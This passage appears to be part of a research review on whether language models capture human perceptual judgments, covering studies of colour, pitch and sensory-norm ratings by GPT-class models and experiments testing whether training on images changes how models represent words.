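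Kawakita and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the hex codes of the 93 colours that their human participants had rated. The models rated each pair of colours from 0 (very similar) to 7 (very different), and the researchers averaged the ratings over five rounds. The table compares the ratings from each source, including 257 people with red-green colour blindness, with those from people with typical vision. The last column gives the matching rate under Gromov-Wasserstein alignment, which would be about 1 per cent by chance.

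| Source of the distances | Rank correlation | Colours matched (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4 |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8 |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4 |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5 |

GPT-4's ratings were so close to people's that aligning the two sets correctly matched 85 of the 93 colours. They resembled the ratings of people with typical colour vision more than those of colour-blind people. They correlated with colour-blind people's ratings at 0.67, but the alignment matched only one colour. GPT-4 is unlikely to have recalled the human ratings, because they were published in 2023, the same year the tested version came out.

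Kawakita and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 did not simply reproduce distances in RGB or CIELAB. The higher correlation supports this, but the gap between 91.4 and 4.3 per cent probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Gromov-Wasserstein alignment depends on the sizes of the distances, and GPT-4 used the same bounded scale and labels as the people, while CIELAB distances have no such upper limit. One could make the comparison fairer by first converting the CIELAB distances so that they level off, as Abdou and colleagues did in their experiment on colour words.

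The experiment also used hex codes rather than colour words. A hex code specifies how much red, green and blue a colour contains, so GPT-4 was given a physical description of every colour. The result shows that GPT-4 can turn such descriptions into human-like judgments, which doesn't require its vector for "red" to be close to its vector for "orange".

### Sounds, tastes and instruments

Kawakita and colleagues took the idea of using hex codes from an earlier version of *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024). The study asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for similarity ratings in six domains. Each prompt included three example pairs with their human ratings. The table gives the highest correlation the study highlights for each domain.

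| Domain | Items | Correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 8 sound levels | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | 14 colours | 0.84 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 16 recordings | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 10 flavours, such as salt and quinine | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

The figure for consonants is better than it looks, because the ratings of two halves of the human group correlated at only 0.63, compared with 0.95 for pitch. Marjieh and colleagues collected the consonant and pitch ratings themselves, so the models could not have memorised them.

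The three highest correlations are for pitch, loudness and colour, the domains in which a number or a code can specify the item. This makes arithmetic a serious alternative to any richer knowledge of the senses. The distance between two tones in semitones, the smallest steps on a piano, is

12 · log₂(f₁ / f₂)

where f₁ and f₂ are their frequencies. People hear tones as less similar the farther apart they are, except that tones an octave (12 semitones) apart sound rather alike. The models' ratings also rose at the octave. But an octave is a doubling of frequency, as any introduction to music theory explains, so a model could produce this pattern by dividing one number by the other.

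Marjieh and colleagues tested whether the models relied on a memorised table of note frequencies. They shifted the tones by a tenth of a semitone, so the frequencies no longer matched any standard note, and GPT-4's correlation rose slightly to 0.95. This makes a memorised table unlikely, but the models could still have used arithmetic, since the frequencies of two notes an octave apart still have a ratio between 1.98 and 2.02.

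For colour, they replaced the hex codes with other descriptions. GPT-4's similarity judgments correlated with people's at 0.84 when it was given codes, 0.79 when given colour names, and 0.77 when it saw the colours as images. The names, such as "guppie green" and "blue bolt", came from a website that lists names with their codes, so GPT-4 may have been able to recover roughly the right codes. That explanation is harder to apply to a third replacement, in which GPT-4 judged the similarity of two colours only from tags that seventeen people had used to describe them. The correlation fell to 0.53, which still shows that loose verbal associations carry a good deal of information about how colours look.

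The study also had the models name the 330 Munsell colours, choosing from 15 names, in English and in Russian. Russian has separate basic words for dark blue ("siniy") and light blue ("goluboy"). GPT-4 made the same distinction. Its most common name was "siniy" for 18 of the colours and "goluboy" for 33, compared with 29 and 26 for Russian speakers. In English, it overused "turquoise", which was its most common name for 46 colours, compared with 15 for people. Its naming got worse when the prompt gave CIELAB coordinates instead of hex codes, but its similarity ratings did not. Marjieh and colleagues suspect that naming relies on pairings of names and hex codes in the source code of web pages.

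### Rotating the colours

One way to make memorised codes useless is to change their meanings. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, compare this to being lost in the woods. If someone points east and tells you it is north, you will take west for south, because you still know how the directions relate to each other.

Patel and Pavlick tested GPT-3 and four sizes of GPT-2, all trained only on text. For colour, the prompt listed 63 RGB codes with their names: the six primary and secondary colours and 57 others from one region of colour space, such as the reds. The model then had to name codes from a different region, such as the blues. In the rotated version, they rotated the whole colour space by 90, 180 or 270 degrees before pairing codes with names. A 90-degree rotation might give "green" the code of cyan and "blue" the code of black, but the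 distance between green and blue would stay the same. In the random version, they shuffled the names among the codes, which does not preserve the distances.

The test for compass directions used small grids of zeros with a single 1 marking the position. The prompt showed examples of, say, north and east, and the model had to name south and west. The table gives GPT-3's accuracy in per cent for its first answer and for the best of three.

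| Task | Original | Rotated | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, first answer | 23 | 21 | 11 |
| Colours, best of three | 34 | 36 | 13 |
| Directions, first answer | 30 | 29 | 8 |
| Directions, best of three | 60 | 61 | 9 |

Rotation made no real difference, but shuffling did. The largest GPT-2 showed little of this pattern for colours, scoring 19, 18 and 16 per cent when judged on the best of three answers. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a look-up table could hardly explain GPT-3's 36 per cent on rotated colours. Coelho Mollo and Millière take the colour results as a sign that the model may arrange its colour terms almost like RGB space.

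The model can't be relying on a table memorised in training, but it could be copying from the examples in the prompt. It could find the example whose code is closest to the new one and repeat its name. "Blue" is always among the examples, and the scoring accepts part of a name, so answering "blue" counts as correct for "navy blue" and "pastel blue". Rotation keeps the nearest code nearest, so this method works just as well in the rotated version, and it fails when the names are shuffled. It would therefore produce the pattern in the results table without any information about colours. Patel and Pavlick report the same trends with lower scores when they required the full name, so copying is probably not the whole explanation.

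The results for directions are more convincing because copying can't produce a word that is missing from the examples. To answer "south", GPT-3 had to combine the position of north in the prompt with the relation between the two words, which it could only have learned from text. This is some evidence that a model uses a learned structure of relations, although four pairs of opposites make a much simpler structure than a colour space.

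### Senses and body parts

Ratings of single words cover more of the vocabulary than judgments of colours and tones do. In the Lancaster norms, a published collection, people rated how strongly they experience a concept through each of six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions with five parts of the body. The Glasgow norms cover less physical dimensions, such as how pleasant a word is or how easy it is to picture. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the instructions from both collections and compared the models' ratings with people's for the 4,442 words that the collections share.

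The median correlation with people's ratings on the Glasgow dimensions was 0.64 for GPT-3.5 and 0.77 for GPT-4. On the senses and body parts, it was 0.35 for GPT-3.5 and 0.57 for GPT-4. Both models' correlations were above 0.90 for pleasantness, but only 0.38 and 0.58 for involvement of the feet and legs. The final version, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), also compared how similar words were to each other across several dimensions. According to Hong Kong Polytechnic University, where some of the team work, the models were closest to people on the non-sensory dimensions, less close on the senses and least close on movement.

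Both sets of norms were public before the models came out, so the models may have recalled the ratings. However, the Lancaster ratings for the senses and the body parts appear in the same table. If GPT-4 had memorised it, one would expect similar correlations for vision and for the feet, but they were 0.76 and 0.58.

A high correlation can also hide a consistent bias, because it doesn't change when a model rates everything a point too high. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that larger models' ratings were closer to people's overall, but that GPT-4o gave higher ratings than people for hearing, touch and inner sensations. GPT-4 gave the highest possible rating for vision to a large share of the words.

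### Did training with images help?

Xu and colleagues looked for signs that learning from images as well as text had helped GPT-4. Its advantage over GPT-3.5 tended to be larger on dimensions more closely tied to vision in people's ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.77 across the 18 dimensions. On how easy a word is to picture, GPT-3.5's ratings correlated with people's at 0.26 and GPT-4's at 0.91. In the final version of the paper, the image-trained GPT-4 and Gemini also came closer to people's ratings than the text-only GPT-3.5 and PaLM.

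These models differ in much more than whether they were trained on images, though. GPT-3.5's 0.26 is so low that it may be the result of a misinterpreted question, and a better text-only model might have made the same gain. Marjieh and colleagues looked for a special benefit for colour and didn't find one. GPT-4's correlations exceeded the average of the other models by 0.15 for colour, but also by 0.16 for pitch and taste, which it can hardly have learned from images.

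Results from newer models suggest that images matter even less. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) had 21 models rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, including colour, touch, movement and emotion. The first two columns of figures below show how well the models' ratings correlated with people's, for the average of five sensory dimensions and for movement alone. The last column is from a different task, in which the models listed properties of abstract words.

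| Model | Sensory ratings | Movement ratings | Listing properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 8B (text only) | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (text only) | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.09 | 0.49 | 0.27 |

The text-only Qwen3 8B gave ratings of sensory content that were far closer to people's ratings than those of Qwen3-VL 8B, which has the same family and size but takes images. Training with images is therefore neither necessary nor enough for good sensory ratings. However, only comparisons between models that are otherwise matched can isolate its effect.

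The old weakness on senses has largely gone in the best models, but the weakness on movement remains. The small Gemma did much better on movement than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Gemini's low score does not show that text lacks the information. Gemini may have interpreted the movement question differently from the people who answered it, and because movement is measured by that question alone, a misunderstanding would affect the whole score.

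### Listing instead of rating

Chlapanis and colleagues' other task tests what models associate with words when the prompt doesn't mention senses or emotions. The models listed four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice". Another model sorted the answers into four categories: sensory and motor content, inner states and emotions, social content, and mere verbal association. The score measures whether models and people give answers in the same categories for the same nouns.

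The highest score was 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. Models gave too many verbal associations and too few inner states, and larger models did no better. On the 93 nouns that occur in both tasks, the models reached 78 per cent of the human level in ratings but only 32 per cent in listing. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can supply the relevant information when asked directly but don't draw on it spontaneously as people do.

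Some of the difference may be stylistic. Models that had not yet been trained as assistants were moderately closer to people, so assistant training may teach a model to answer with something like a dictionary entry. The gap is also less specific to abstract words than the paper suggests. In a second experiment, models scored between 0.36 and 0.53 on concrete words, far below the 0.92 for people.

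### When a picture makes the answer worse

*Real Images, Worse Judgments* (Jiang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether showing a model a picture of what a word refers to improves its judgments about the word. Five image-reading models rated about 2,100 words for how concrete they are, on a scale from 1 to 5, or how easily they evoke a mental image, from 1 to 7. The table shows the typical error (the root mean square difference from people's ratings) of one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL. The last column uses photographs retrieved for the word, and the one before it uses photographs retrieved for other words.

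| Words | No image | White image | Wrong photo | Matching photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Concrete | 1.14 | 1.28 | 1.38 | 0.82 |
| Hard to picture | 1.64 | 1.65 | 1.53 | 2.34 |
| Easy to picture | 1.11 | 1.21 | 1.78 | 1.01 |

Matching photographs made ratings more accurate for concrete words and less accurate for abstract ones, because they tended to push the ratings up. This reduces the error for words that people rate high and increases it for the others. People rated "nature" at 2.92 for concreteness, while Qwen2.5-VL gave it 3 with a white image and 5 with a photograph. The model apparently rated how concrete the picture was, rather than the word. Wrong photographs had no such consistent effect, so the increase depended on some match between picture and word.

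Fifty people who rated 500 of the words with the same kinds of image also gave higher ratings with photographs, but they didn't lose as much accuracy. Warning the models in the prompt that the image might be irrelevant reduced their errors most for words that are hard to picture. For concrete words, Qwen2.5-VL did better without the warning.

### Colours in translation and in metaphor

Translating colour words tests whether a model connects them through the colours they name. For *Colour in Translation*, Mylonas, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) collected 70,052 names for 600 colours from speakers of American English, British English, French, Greek and Himba, a language of Namibia. They estimated that covering the whole colour space takes 47 names in American English and 7 in Himba. They used these data to build a benchmark that gives each translation one score for how closely its characters match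 the expected word and another for the distance between the colours that speakers of the two languages use the words for.

Their trial with one language model showed what they call a "lexical-perceptual disconnect", meaning that the two kinds of accuracy did not go together. They conclude that language models lack perceptual grounding in colour translation. But part of the problem lies in the languages. Greek has one basic word for light blue, "galazio", and another for dark blue, "ble", so a translator given only the word "blue" has to guess, however well they see. A fairer test of the model would also supply the colour, as Marjieh and colleagues did when they asked for Russian names.

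*Statistical or Embodied?*, a study in *Cognitive Science*, compared how people with typical colour vision, colour-blind people, painters and ChatGPT chose colours for abstract words such as "physics" and for made-up words. They also interpreted familiar metaphors, such as being "on red alert", and new ones, such as "a very pink party". Colour-blind people and those with typical colour vision gave very similar associations. Co-author Douglas Guilbeault said in an interview with AIhub, *Statistical or embodied?* (2026), that ChatGPT also had strong associations, but often different ones.

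Guilbeault argues that if colour-blind people understood colour words through statistics alone, they should resemble the model more than they resemble other people. They don't, which suggests that they draw on experience, including emotions, sounds and the colours they can see. This is a reasonable conclusion about people, but the study supports less general conclusions about models because the one it tested was GPT-3.5, according to Stanford University (2025). Another co-author, Ethan Nadler, told the university that the results point to "the limits of computational models of the mind", but results from one older model can't establish such limits. In *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 how strongly 71 colours go with various concepts, and its ratings correlated strongly with people's. GPT-4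 was trained on images as well as text, so this doesn't show that text alone would have been enough.

### When answers and vectors disagree

GPT-4's colour ratings match people's far better than the vectors of any language model have matched CIELAB. The comparison is between different models, and Kawakita and colleagues stress that they could not examine GPT-4's vectors. Still, a single model could easily show both results. Suppose its vectors have two entries, one for hue and one for everything else about how people use the word:

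| Word | Hue | Other use |
|---|---|---|
| red | 0 | 0 |
| orange | 1 | 6 |
| blue | 5 | 0 |

The distance between the whole vectors for "red" and "orange" is √(1 + 36) ≈ 6.1, and the distance between those for "red" and "blue" is 5, so red is closer to blue. But a question about colour can lead the model to use only the first entry, where red is 1 away from orange and 5 away from blue. RSA would give this model a poor score even though it answers perfectly. A model can also answer without relying on the words' vectors, by calculating with the numbers in a hex code.

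The opposite case occurs in the two smaller Gemma 3 models that Chlapanis and colleagues examined internally. The smaller model's sensory ratings did not correlate with people's (−0.09), and the larger model's correlated only weakly (0.33). Chlapanis and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For most dimensions, the best feature's correlation with people's ratings was 0.6 to 0.8, and features also tracked the sensory dimensions that the models rated badly.

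Choosing the best of many features inflates such correlations, but with 751 nouns, even the best of several thousand random features would rarely exceed about 0.15. A more serious worry is that a single feature for concrete things could correlate with colour, shape and touch, since such things tend to have all three. Amplifying the best sensory feature in the smaller model raised the share of sensory and motor properties it listed by 5.3 percentage points, so the feature can at least influence what the model writes. The model's poor ratings therefore don't prove that it lacks information about the senses, since it may only have failed to connect that information with a question about a scale from 1 to 7.

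## Does training with images change how a model represents words?

A model trained on both images and text may become good at describing photographs without any change to its vector for "red". To find out whether the images changed how the model represents the word, an experimenter has to test it on text alone and compare it with a model that has the same design and training text but never received the images. GPT-3.5 differs from GPT-4 in much more than image training, so GPT-4's better sensory ratings can't show that images helped.

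### Why an ordinary language model won't do

It is tempting to use an existing language model such as BERT for the comparison. But image-trained models learn from captions or from the speech in videos, and this text differs from the books and web pages that BERT learned from. Captions describe what is in view, mostly in short, concrete sentences, and people in cooking videos talk about knives and onions far more than an encyclopedia does. A model may get better at questions about objects just by reading more of this text. Its lead over BERT is the sum of two differences:

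image-trained − BERT = (image-trained − twin) + (twin − BERT)

Only the first bracket measures the effect of the images. Oscar's large lead over BERT on objects' colours and materials is a total of this kind, so we can't tell from it how much the images contributed.

### VideoBERT and VisualBERT

In *Does Vision-and-Language Pretraining Improve Lexical Grounding?*, Yun, Sun and Pavlick (2021) trained text-only versions of two models, VideoBERT and VisualBERT. VideoBERT was trained on about 300,000 YouTube cooking videos, represented as transcribed speech combined with codes for 1.5-second stretches of video. VisualBERT was trained on photographs with five captions each, from the COCO dataset. Both models were trained to predict hidden words and whether text and pictures belonged together. The text-only versions had the same architecture, starting point and settings, and were trained on the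 same speech or captions without the pictures. Instead of matching text to pictures, they were trained to predict whether sentences belonged together.

One test used questions about everyday physics, such as whether to rub furniture with steel wool or a cotton ball to remove its gloss. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three ways of reading the answer from a model's hidden states. Guessing would score 50%.

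| Model | Linear probe | Small neural network | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 55.4 | 58.0 | 60.1 |
| VideoBERT's twin | 57.9 | 59.0 | 62.4 |
| VideoBERT | 58.5 | 58.6 | 63.7 |
| VisualBERT's twin | 54.8 | 56.8 | 58.6 |
| VisualBERT | 55.8 | 59.1 | 61.7 |

With the linear probe, VideoBERT scores 3.1 points higher than BERT, but its text-only twin scores 2.4 points higher, so the video adds 0.6 points. VisualBERT scores only 0.4 points higher than BERT but 1.0 point higher than its text-only twin, because training on captions alone lowered the score. Comparing the models with BERT would therefore overstate the effect of visual training for VideoBERT and understate it for VisualBERT.

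Yun and colleagues describe the gains as consistent but marginal, although with the small network VideoBERT did slightly worse than its twin. The gains were a few points when the two answers differed by only one or two words, where the choice depends on knowing about a particular thing, such as steel wool.

Another set of probes tested sentence structure, for example whether the hidden states show that a food processor causes the pureeing but isn't aware of it. The image-trained models were ahead in seven of eight comparisons, typically by about half a point. If the eight were independent, chance would produce such a lopsided result about 7 per cent of the time, but they come from only two pairs of models. Each model was also trained only once, so the reported margins of error don't include variation between training runs. On identifying who did what to whom, VideoBERT scored 84.7 and its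 twin 84.3, so BERT's score of 90.1 would again have been a misleading baseline for judging the effect of the video.

The last test is the closest to word meaning. Yun and colleagues collected 11,970 uses of 48 nouns with visual adjectives, such as "sharp knife" and "dull knife", from how-to articles. They sorted each noun's hidden states into as many clusters as it had adjectives, then checked whether the clusters matched the adjectives. The score is

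V = 2hc / (h + c)

where h is 1 if every cluster contains only one adjective, and c is 1 if every adjective stays within one cluster. VideoBERT scored 0.670 and its twin 0.693, while VisualBERT scored 0.558 and its twin 0.537. The differences go in opposite directions and are about the size of the margins of error. Which words the training hid mattered much more. When it hid common cooking words more often, the score of VideoBERT's twin fell from 0.693 to 0.425.

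This test measures grounding only loosely, because the adjective is right next to the noun. A linear probe identified the adjective from the noun's hidden state at least 98 per cent of the time in both models and both twins. A high V requires "sharp" to strongly affect the hidden state of "knife", but it doesn't require that state to contain any information about what a sharp knife looks like.

Yun and colleagues conclude that image training, as practised then, had no clear benefit for language in general, but they don't claim that grounding is unimportant. They stress that the training data were narrow while most of the tests used general text, and this mismatch might have hidden a benefit. Both models are also very small by current standards, with 125 million parameters for VideoBERT and 109 million for VisualBERT.

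### Before and after

Many later image-trained models began as finished language models. Their developers attached a vision encoder, which turns an image into vectors, and continued training on images with text. Researchers can compare the model before and after this step without training a matched model for comparison. The weakness of this design is that the later model was also trained on captions, questions and answers that were not in the earlier model's training data.

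*Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) compared seven such pairs on their knowledge of categories, for example that a dog is a canine, a mammal and an animal. The test has 148,020 questions about written descriptions of scenes. If a description mentions a dog, the model might be asked whether the scene contains any mammals. It gets credit only if it also correctly answers four versions of the question that substitute a wrong category, such as fruit. The image-trained model did better on this text-only test in six of the seven pairs.

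The other results don't fit the idea that images taught the models more about categories, even though that would explain this one. When asked directly about categories, such as whether a cat is an animal, the two models in most pairs did about equally well. Qin and colleagues also compared the vectors the models use to score each possible next word. The RSA scores between the two models in a pair were 0.95 to 0.99, and both models matched a reference taxonomy about equally well, at 0.38 to 0.43. They conclude that image training improved how the models use their knowledge much more than the knowledge itself.

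The image-trained model starts out with the other model's vectors, so the values near 1 show only that further training moved those vectors very little. They don't show where the vectors would have ended up in a model that had seen images from the start. The better use of knowledge could also come from practice at answering questions about scenes. Qin and colleagues checked for memorised answers by removing the descriptions, and accuracy on the original questions fell to between 49 and 60 per cent, where guessing would give 50. This check doesn't rule out an effect of practice, which can also help with new scenes.

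They also looked for evidence that the pictures themselves mattered. The image-trained version of Qwen2.5 did better on categories whose members look alike, such as horses and other equines. The effect of visual similarity was 0.52 (standard error 0.19), compared with a non-significant 0.23 (0.17) for the text-only version. But the difference of 0.29 has a standard error of about 0.25 if we treat the two estimates as independent, so it could easily be due to chance.

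Sauter, Zuidema and de Heer Kloots (2025), in *The Curious Case of Visual Grounding*, asked whether images help a model group words by meaning, and whether it matters if the model learned from text or from speech. They used 117 words in nine groups, including vegetables, vehicles, emotions and legal terms. They projected each model's vectors onto the eight dimensions that best separated the groups, then calculated a silhouette score for each word:

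s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is a word's average distance to the other words in its group, and b is its average distance to the words in the nearest other group. The score approaches 1 when groups are tight and far apart, and is about 0 when they overlap. The table gives the average scores at one layer of each model.

| Model | Learned from | Concrete groups | Abstract groups |
|---|---|---|---|
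| BERT | text | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| VG-BERT | text and images | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| wav2vec2 | speech | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| FaST-VGS+ | speech and images | 0.21 | 0.14 |

After image training, the groups were clearer in the text models but much less clear in the speech models. Image training also changed the speech models more. The CKA between the projections before and after it was about 0.75 for text and 0.46 for speech. FaST-VGS+ became better at recognising the same word in different recordings, but not at placing synonyms together. This makes sense if a model needs to identify the words in a spoken caption before it can match the caption to a photograph.

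The gain in the text models may not come from the images. The abstract groups gained 0.08, almost as much as the concrete groups' 0.10, although photographs show very little of an abstract subject such as law. VG-BERT was also trained on captions that BERT was not, and separating their effect from that of the images would require a matching model trained on the captions alone. The absolute scores also warrant some caution, because a projection fitted to the labels of only 117 words could separate even random vectors.

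### Starting words from pictures

*Augustinian BabyLM* (Bylinina, 2026) avoids the problem of captions by using images only once, before training. Bylinina ran 563,000 labelled image regions through a vision model trained without text. The average of the resulting vectors for a word replaced the usual random numbers as that word's starting vector, so the vector for "banana" started as an average over pictures of bananas. The language model then trained on 9.9 million words of text in ten passes. A baseline with random starting vectors trained on the same text.

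Training moved the visual vectors far from their starting positions, and their average cosine with those positions fell from 1 to about 0.15. But RSA between the final vectors and the starting ones was still 0.31, compared with 0.10 for the same words in the baseline. These results are compatible because RSA depends only on how the words are arranged relative to each other. Suppose two words start at (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), with a cosine of 0.8, and training turns both by 90 degrees, to (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). Each now has a cosine of 0 with its starting position, but the cosine between the two is still 0.8.

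The visual start also raised scores on COMPS, a test in which a model has to prefer true statements about the properties of things, by 1.3 points on average, with gains in all nine configurations. Bylinina then built a test of 7,416 items on colour, material, size and shape, in which the model should, for example, find "A cucumber is green" more likely than "A dune is green". Three training runs showed gains of 2.2, 2.7 and 2.9 points over the baseline, with the largest gains on colour.

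It is less clear whether the pictures of particular words caused these gains. Words with pictures tend to be common, and after matching for frequency, noun pairs whose starting vectors came from pictures gained 1.2 points, while pairs without such vectors gained 1.0. Bylinina also made artificial pictures for 1,155 more words, which brought no further gain. But this was a weak test, because the new starting vectors were very similar to one another, with an average cosine of 0.71 compared with 0.002 for the real ones. The model may benefit from any well-structured starting vectors, whatever they depict. Starting each word from the pictures of a different word would test this.

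### What text already supplies

One reason for the small gains may be that text already contains most of what images would add. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) found in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* that a text-only model's representations can become more similar to a vision model's when the text-only model is asked to imagine seeing something. For each of 1,024 Wikipedia captions paired with images, they found the caption's nearest neighbours in the language model Qwen3-32B and counted how many were also neighbours of the matching image in DINOv2, a vision model trained only on images.

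Wang and colleagues prompted Qwen3 to imagine seeing what a caption describes, then averaged its hidden states over the 128 tokens it generated. This average agreed better with the vision model DINOv2 than it did without the instruction. Asking Qwen3 to imagine hearing the scene lowered agreement with DINOv2 and raised agreement with a model of sounds.

One example caption is about nasi goreng Pattaya, fried rice wrapped in an omelette. Without the instruction, Qwen3 wrote about the countries where people eat it, and the caption's neighbours included a lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the instruction, it described the rice, the omelette and the toppings, and the neighbours were other dishes.

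Agreement fell when Wang and colleagues removed sensory words from the continuations, and also when they added random visual words to the captions, so the details have to fit the scene. The instruction didn't help when they took the hidden states from the prompt and caption alone. The improvement therefore depends on the text that the model writes. This shows that a text-only model can supply facts about what things look like, but not that its vectors for the original words were already arranged visually. Applying a static embedding to the same continuations would show how much of the improvement comes from the added words alone.

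These facts help a little with a practical task. When Qwen3-14B answered yes-or-no questions about images from written captions, telling it to imagine seeing the scene raised its score from 64.8 to 67.1.

The language component of an image-trained model influences how the model names the colours it sees. In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) had such models name each of 957 colour samples 100 times. Twenty-one names, such as "green", "teal" and "beige", appeared in every model's answers. One family of models had the same vision encoder and training method but language components of different sizes. In that family, the 21 shared names made up 73 per cent of answers with one billion parameters, 60 per cent with eight billion and 79 per cent with fourteen billion. "Brown" made up 10 per cent of answers from the smallest model and 3 per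 cent with eight billion parameters.

The shares go down and then up, so size alone doesn't explain them, and some of the variation may come from separate training runs. The experiment suggests that the language component helps choose between a general name like "blue" and a specific one like "light blue", but it doesn't show that this component learned the arrangement of colours from text.

There is also evidence that images can teach relations between words that are usually studied in text. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) gave pictures of written words to vision models trained without captions. In the two largest DINOv3 models, a country's capital was among the country's ten nearest neighbours, out of 1,560 candidates, 60 per cent of the time. For synonyms, the rates were only 6 and 10 per cent. The training images can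 contain writing, though, so the models may have learned partly from words that appear together in pictures.

Text probably can't account for all of the small gains. In Bylinina's baseline, the arrangement of the words had little in common with the arrangement of their pictures, although a model trained on far more than 9.9 million words might match the pictures more closely.

### Does the training reach the words?

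Image-trained models usually learn by describing pictures or answering questions about them. They can succeed by reading the answer from the image, without changing how they process the word "red" when no image is present. Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, tested this on Qwen2.5, Mistral NeMo and their image-trained versions. The models had to count the rectangles and trapeziums drawn by a short program. The program lists the lines by their coordinates in random order, so the shapes are hard to count from the code but much easier to count with the finished picture.

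Given only the code, the image-trained models did about as well as the originals, and far worse than they did with the picture. Linear probes for the number of each shape were about equally accurate for both versions. Singh and colleagues also fitted linear maps to match each program's hidden states with DINOv2's vector for its picture, and image training didn't improve the match.

They then changed the training objective. One copy of the image-trained Qwen2.5, the teacher, received the picture, and another copy, the student, received only the code. Training adjusted the student to minimise

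(1 / Ld) Σ_ℓ ‖ĥ_student(ℓ) − ĥ_teacher(ℓ)‖²

where ĥ(ℓ) is the hidden state at layer ℓ just before the answer, scaled to length 1, L is the number of layers and d is the number of entries in a hidden state. The student thus learned to reach, from code alone, the state that the picture would have produced. Neither copy received a question or the correct counts. The student became better at counting the shapes, and although it had trained on drawings with at most four, it also improved on drawings with up to eight. The gains were modest when the prompt included solved examples.

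This is the most direct evidence that the usual objective leaves out visual structure the model could use. If text had already supplied all of that structure, copying the teacher should not have helped. But the teacher's hidden states contain information about the counts, and the student practised on the same kind of programs that appear in the test, so it may have learned a skill for these drawings rather than a general ability to visualise text. The method has also been tested on only this task.

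Training on images from the beginning might also improve how a model represents words more than adding images to a finished model does. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of six sizes on 250 billion tokens of text, with and without another 75 billion tokens of material that combines images and text. Average scores on 16 text benchmarks were about the same, but the models trained with images did better on written questions about mazes and maps, and their lead grew with size. Wu and colleagues think the models learned about spatial relations from images and applied this to text. However, the additional material also contains captions and other writing that the text-only models never read. Isolating the effect of the images would require training the text-only models on that writing too.

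Other results are mixed. *Beyond Language Modeling* gave every model 520 billion tokens of text.

The 2026 paper found that adding video slightly improved prediction on one collection of text, but on another, every mixture with images or video did worse than text alone. In *EgoBabyVLM* (2026), which includes recordings from wearable cameras, training on speech and images together helped the text component little or not at all, and often made it worse. Speech in everyday recordings is often only loosely related to what the camera records. Text seems to help vision more reliably, since *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) found that a larger share of text in the training data improved both image understanding and image generation.

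### Changes that averages hide

The gains may also look small because most tests cover abilities that there is no reason to expect images to improve. Wu and colleagues' average over 16 benchmarks obscures the better results on mazes and maps. Most of the standard tests that Bylinina ran without further training concern grammar or reasoning, and only one of them, COMPS, showed a reliable benefit.

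Even a test of object properties can miss part of the change. In Bylinina's experiment, function words such as "the" and "every" also received visual starting vectors because they appear in captions. Each vector was an average over many scenes. For these words, RSA with the visual vectors was 0.45 at the end of training and about zero in the baseline. The model's average loss when predicting these words while they were hidden also fell by 0.080, which means that it gave the correct word about 8 per cent more probability (e^0.080 ≈ 1.08). This improvement did not show up in any of the benchmarks, and it is unclear what an average of many images adds to the meaning of a word like "the".

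Better tests would target properties that pictures show and text tends to leave out. The comparisons by Yun et al., Qin et al. and Sauter et al. use questions and categories rather than physical measurements. A study of otherwise matched models, trained with and without images, could test whether images bring the distances between representations of colour words closer to CIELAB distances, or representations of verbs closer to recorded trajectories.

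### No twins for the leading models

The leading models of 2026 learn from images as well as text, and their developers have not published matching models trained only on text. If a developer adds images to a finished language model, the versions before and after could at least be compared. A model that learns from both from the start has no earlier text-only version, so making a matching model would require a second training run, at enormous cost, for a model that few people would want to use. The developer would also have to keep the captions while removing the images, or the comparison would again confuse the effect of the images with the effect of the text.

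Few open models have published versions from both before and after image training. Singh and colleagues needed such pairs and found only three suitable families. They dropped one, LLaVA, because it did no better with the picture than with the code. Without a version from before image training, outsiders can't tell which of a closed model's answers that training improved.

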